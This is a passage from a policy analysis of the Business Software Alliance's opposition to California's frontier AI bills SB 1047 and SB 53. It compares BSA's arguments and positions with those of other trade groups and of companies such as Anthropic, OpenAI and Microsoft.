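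The overlap is weak evidence that BSA influenced Newsom, because other opponents had made the same argument. CalChamber's coalition told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill regulated the technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) publicised the same objection to the April draft. The idea was also familiar outside California, since Colorado had passed a law on high-risk uses of AI earlier that year.

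Newsom's veto message contains no trace of the argument BSA developed most fully, about dividing duties between developers and deployers, and it names no trade group. One might expect to see that argument if he had drawn on BSA's letters in particular. BSA may have spoken to his office in private, but no known document shows that it did.

### SB 53 as a test of what BSA wanted

Wiener's next bill, SB 53 of 2025, gives some idea of what would have satisfied BSA. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The group reported in June 2025, and SB 53 took up some of its recommendations. The bill relied mainly on disclosure, requiring large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model and notify the state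 of serious incidents.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Wiener left out much of what had made SB 1047 controversial:

- the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk;
- the duty to be able to carry out a full shutdown;
- the Board of Frontier Models;
- the duties of companies that operate computing clusters;
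- penalties tied to the cost of training a model.

Even so, BSA took a harder formal position on SB 53 than it had in 2024. Its letter of 21 August 2025 to the Assembly Appropriations Committee was headed "OPPOSE", with no "unless amended" in the heading or the text (BSA, 2025). BSA argued that the bill regulated a technology instead of its high-risk uses, was too prescriptive, defined catastrophic risk and dangerous capabilities too vaguely, relied on outside audits too early and set unworkable rules for reporting incidents.

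BSA reused much of its 2024 letter, including the recipe example and the example of an employee who gains access to a model's weights through a clerical error. In the second example, BSA even kept SB 1047's term "covered model", although SB 53 was about "foundation models". The example was accurate again, because this version of Wiener's SB 53 counted any unauthorised access to the weights as an incident, a fault that legislators had fixed in SB 1047 the year before.

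Some of BSA's new points were good. The August text defined dangerous capabilities to include the ability to "assist in a cyberattack", which could describe almost any model that writes code. BSA also argued that AI auditing had few agreed standards. Legislators had already partly accepted this by delaying the audits until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

BSA's objection to SB 53's reporting deadline was weaker. In 2024 it had called SB 1047's 72-hour deadline unreasonable. SB 53 allowed 15 days, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. BSA called the 15 days unreasonable too and repeated its complaint about "short-fuse" reporting, even though the usual deadline was now five times longer. It did raise a fair new question about whether the deadline ran from when a company suspected an incident or from when it confirmed one.

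BSA dropped one important complaint, that the bill blurred the roles of developers and deployers, perhaps because SB 53 mostly required developers to describe their own practices. It also added a preference for a single national law, which does not appear in its 2024 letters on SB 1047.

Legislators amended SB 53 again on 5 September, two weeks after BSA wrote, and met several of its objections. They removed the audits, narrowed the definitions and required reports of unauthorised access only when it resulted in death or injury. They also simplified what developers had to disclose and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They kept the 15-day deadline and the focus on models.

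The committee's analysis for 11 September still listed BSA, under the name "Business Software Association", among the outright opponents, while CalChamber and TechNet had moved from outright opposition to "oppose unless amended". The staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, so the list does not show what BSA thought of the final text. But BSA's August letter suggests that removing SB 1047's harshest provisions would not have been enough. Its first objection was to regulating frontier models as such, and no amendment could meet that objection without turning the bill into a different law.

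By contrast, the frontier developer Anthropic supported SB 53 and told the committee that the bill would formalise what many such companies already did. Anthropic named OpenAI and Microsoft among those with similar practices, and both were on BSA's membership list in August 2025.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law uses the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations, exempts smaller models, and covers large ones wherever a company deploys them, so both main criticisms in his veto message also apply to it. His signature suggests that neither criticism was decisive by itself, and that he cared more about how much the law demanded of developers and whether experts supported it.

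## How did BSA differ from the bill's other industry opponents?

Much of the industry shared BSA's main complaint about SB 1047, but BSA took a softer position than the other large trade groups. Those groups opposed the bill outright and asked Newsom to veto it, while BSA did neither. BSA also accepted that California could regulate AI. It wanted to place duties on companies that use AI, whereas other groups wanted to punish the people who misuse it.

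### The other trade groups

More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed the bill, over three times as many as supported it, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. Among the trade groups, four make the best comparison with BSA:

- CalChamber led a coalition that wrote to legislators in March and May and asked Newsom for a veto on 6 September. Its members included TechNet, a lobby for technology companies.
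- SIIA signed the coalition's letters in March and May, then made its own veto request with the Consumer Technology Association on 30 August.
- Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed the bill from March. In August it asked for a veto together with NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, and six other organisations.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the national business lobby, wrote to Newsom on 22 August.

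BSA did not sign any of the coalition's letters from March, May or September, or either of the other joint veto requests. The floor alert that CalChamber sent legislators on 23 August does not show whether BSA joined, because it names only CalChamber among its backers.

The table also includes California Life Sciences, the only other group that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed as "oppose unless amended" in June.

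| Group | Position in June | Main argument | Open to amendments? | Asked for a veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSA | Oppose unless amended | Regulate high-risk uses and divide duties between developers and deployers | Yes, in principle | No |
| CalChamber coalition | Oppose | The bill regulates the technology itself, and the federal government should lead | Not by August | Yes |
| SIIA, with the Consumer Technology Association | Oppose | Nobody can yet measure the risks reliably, so federal standards should come first | Requested none in August | Yes |
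| Chamber of Progress, later with NetChoice | Oppose | Target misuse instead of model development | Not by August | Yes |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Not listed | The bill is premature and duplicates federal work | Opposed it "as drafted" but proposed no changes | Yes |
| California Life Sciences | Oppose unless amended | Exempt the life sciences | Yes | No known request |

### Sacramento or Washington

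CalChamber's coalition argued from the start that frontier models were a matter for the federal government. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the coalition's warning that a "patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations" would further fracture the rules across the country. SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce made similar arguments in their veto requests.

BSA also worried about conflicts with federal and international efforts, but it did not argue in either of its letters that states should not regulate AI. In April BSA asked California to pass a different law and offered to support enforcement by the state's Attorney General. In June BSA told Bauer-Kahan that governments could "play a vital role in establishing guardrails".

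The gap between BSA and the California Chamber of Commerce was narrower than it first appears, because CalChamber was also open to a state law. In its veto request, CalChamber (2024) said it would support a state executive order, or even a bill the following year, perhaps based on standards from the US AI Safety Institute. BSA's proposed law on high-risk uses, however, did not have to wait for federal standards.

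Unlike BSA, CalChamber's coalition also argued that a threshold based on computing power made the bill both too broad and too narrow, because small models could be more dangerous than large ones. The coalition made this argument in March and again in September. Newsom made much the same point in his veto message.

CalChamber's letters contain both of Newsom's main criticisms, while BSA's contain only the one about high-risk settings. If a trade group shaped his reasoning, it was more likely CalChamber than BSA. But Newsom did not accept CalChamber's case for leaving the matter to the federal government, and he could have reached either criticism without a lobbyist's help.

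### Who should answer for misuse?

BSA and CalChamber objected in almost the same words that developers would be responsible for misuse, including "downstream uses over which they have no control". CalChamber's coalition used that phrase on 26 March, and BSA used it six days later. BSA may have read the coalition's letter, or the two may have shared a draft.

BSA and the other industry opponents proposed different remedies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted CalChamber as wanting liability to rest with "the user who intended to do harm". Chamber of Progress (2024) likewise told senators to address "problematic users, or even problematic applications". BSA wanted the law to impose duties on deployers, which would have meant regulating many ordinary businesses.

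CalChamber represents many businesses that are more likely to use AI than to train frontier models. Its coalition included associations of advertisers and land title companies. BSA's members sell software to companies like these and would have gained from sharing duties with their customers. These different interests may help explain why BSA wrote its own letters, but no known document gives its reasons.

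The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* gave the better example of a developer losing control. It described someone fine-tuning a model on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons data that the original developer had never used.

CalChamber also told legislators that the bill was like requiring engine makers to guarantee that nobody would ever build an unreasonably dangerous car with their engines. The comparison overstated the bill, which by then required AI developers to take reasonable care rather than give a guarantee.

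Anthropic (2024) had answered a similar argument a month earlier. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent this. But a developer can train an AI model to avoid destructive behaviour, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

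Anthropic's answer also applies to BSA's claim that developers have "no control" over later uses. It is most convincing for models that run on the developer's own servers and weaker for open models, because anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards.

### Complaints that BSA did not make

CalChamber strongly objected to the bill's requirement that companies operating large computing clusters check their customers. It argued that collecting customers' personal data would violate their privacy and drive them to cloud providers outside the United States. Anthropic also wanted to delete the checks, because it thought they duplicated federal requirements.

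BSA did not mention these checks in its letters, even though its members Microsoft, Oracle and IBM sell cloud computing. BSA's members may have disagreed about the checks or cared more about other provisions.

CalChamber's criticism of the checks was partly out of date. In August and September it complained that cluster operators would have to predict whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, but the Assembly privacy committee had narrowed the duty in June by replacing "deploy" with "train". Operators still had to judge a customer's intentions, though only when the customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

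In its March letter, Chamber of Progress argued that the bill would hurt competition by entrenching the largest AI companies, because it would treat existing models, and models built on them, more leniently than new ones. BSA did not discuss this. It was concerned that the bill required too much of companies whose models others built on.

The competition argument was stronger in March, when the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, however cheap such a model might become. By June, a newly trained model also had to cost more than $100 million in computing to be covered, which excluded almost all startups.

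Chamber of Progress also dismissed the dangers the bill was meant to prevent as "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". BSA never said anything like this, and it told both committees that it appreciated the bill's intent.

### Which opponents could legislators have won over?

California Life Sciences had the simplest request. At the June hearing, its representative, Dean Grafilo, said the group was discussing an exemption for the life sciences with Wiener's staff, according to CalMatters. Legislators could have granted that without changing the rest of the bill. BSA registered the same position on the bill, but its main request would have made SB 1047 a fundamentally different law.

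The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) became less willing to bargain as the bill changed. In June its lobbyist Ronak Daylami praised the committee's amendments as the most substantial so far but said they did very little about CalChamber's fundamental concerns. By late August CalChamber was telling legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill. Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and their co-signers likewise credited the bill's supporters with amending it in good faith, but thought no amendment could solve the bill's basic problem.

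CalChamber considered the bill beyond repair, largely because it regulated the technology itself. BSA never called it that, which left more room for negotiation on incident reports, certifications and other details. But regulation of the technology itself was also BSA's leading objection, and it is hard to see what compromise on that point BSA could have accepted that CalChamber would have refused.

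Anthropic took a clearer conditional position than BSA in its letter of 23 July, headed "support if amended". It listed the changes it wanted and promised to support the bill if legislators made all of them. Several matched BSA's complaints. Anthropic wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, remove the references to perjury and extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. BSA called a 15-day deadline unreasonable when it opposed SB 53 the following year.

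Unlike BSA, Anthropic proposed a way to keep regulating frontier models. Each developer would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state would act mainly against developers that had no plan, lied about their plan or failed to follow it. If a catastrophe occurred, a poor plan would count against the developer in court, even if someone else had misused the model.

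Legislators made many of these changes in August, and Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the original bill and its own proposal. The company believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It still objected to the customer checks, the reporting deadline and whistleblower protections that it considered too broad.

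### Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta

In August, two of BSA's most prominent members differed from BSA and from each other on the bill. Microsoft said it had not taken a position, according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. Robyn Hines, who worked on state government affairs for Microsoft, said the company would prefer federal legislation but would keep working with Wiener.

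OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that weapons of mass destruction were a national security matter that federal agencies had the expertise to handle. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

BSA's letter went through the bill clause by clause, whereas OpenAI's mostly argued about which level of government should act. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the Board of Frontier Models only to argue that such work belonged with the federal government.

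OpenAI and BSA agreed on hiring as one subject for state laws. Kwon suggested that states could address bias in hiring, and BSA included hiring on its list of high-risk uses. Yet both opposed AB 2930, which covered hiring decisions. KQED reported that OpenAI was among the companies that lobbied against it.

Meta, which is not on either of BSA's membership lists, was most concerned about open-source models. It releases its Llama models for other developers to download and build on. Kevin McKinley, its state policy manager, said Meta shared Wiener's goals but found SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). BSA had been more positive on this issue in June, when it welcomed the change to the shutdown rule.

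### Reading a trade group's position

These differences make it risky to treat a trade association's position as its members' view. BSA's letters do not record what any member thought of the bill. Microsoft and OpenAI both said they preferred federal legislation, but BSA did not make that argument for them.

TechNet's opposition to the bill did not reflect the views of all its members, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Nation (2024). TechNet signed CalChamber's veto request 16 days after Anthropic had told Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

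A company's silence is also hard to interpret. Going by its public statement, Microsoft may really have been undecided, or it may have been content to let BSA criticise the bill while Microsoft stayed on good terms with Wiener.

Lobbying disclosures can't show how much each group spent on SB 1047. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report their total payments and the bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill. BSA's 2024 total would therefore combine any spending on SB 1047 with spending on AB 2930 and other legislation. OpenAI hired its first Sacramento lobbyist only in spring 2024.
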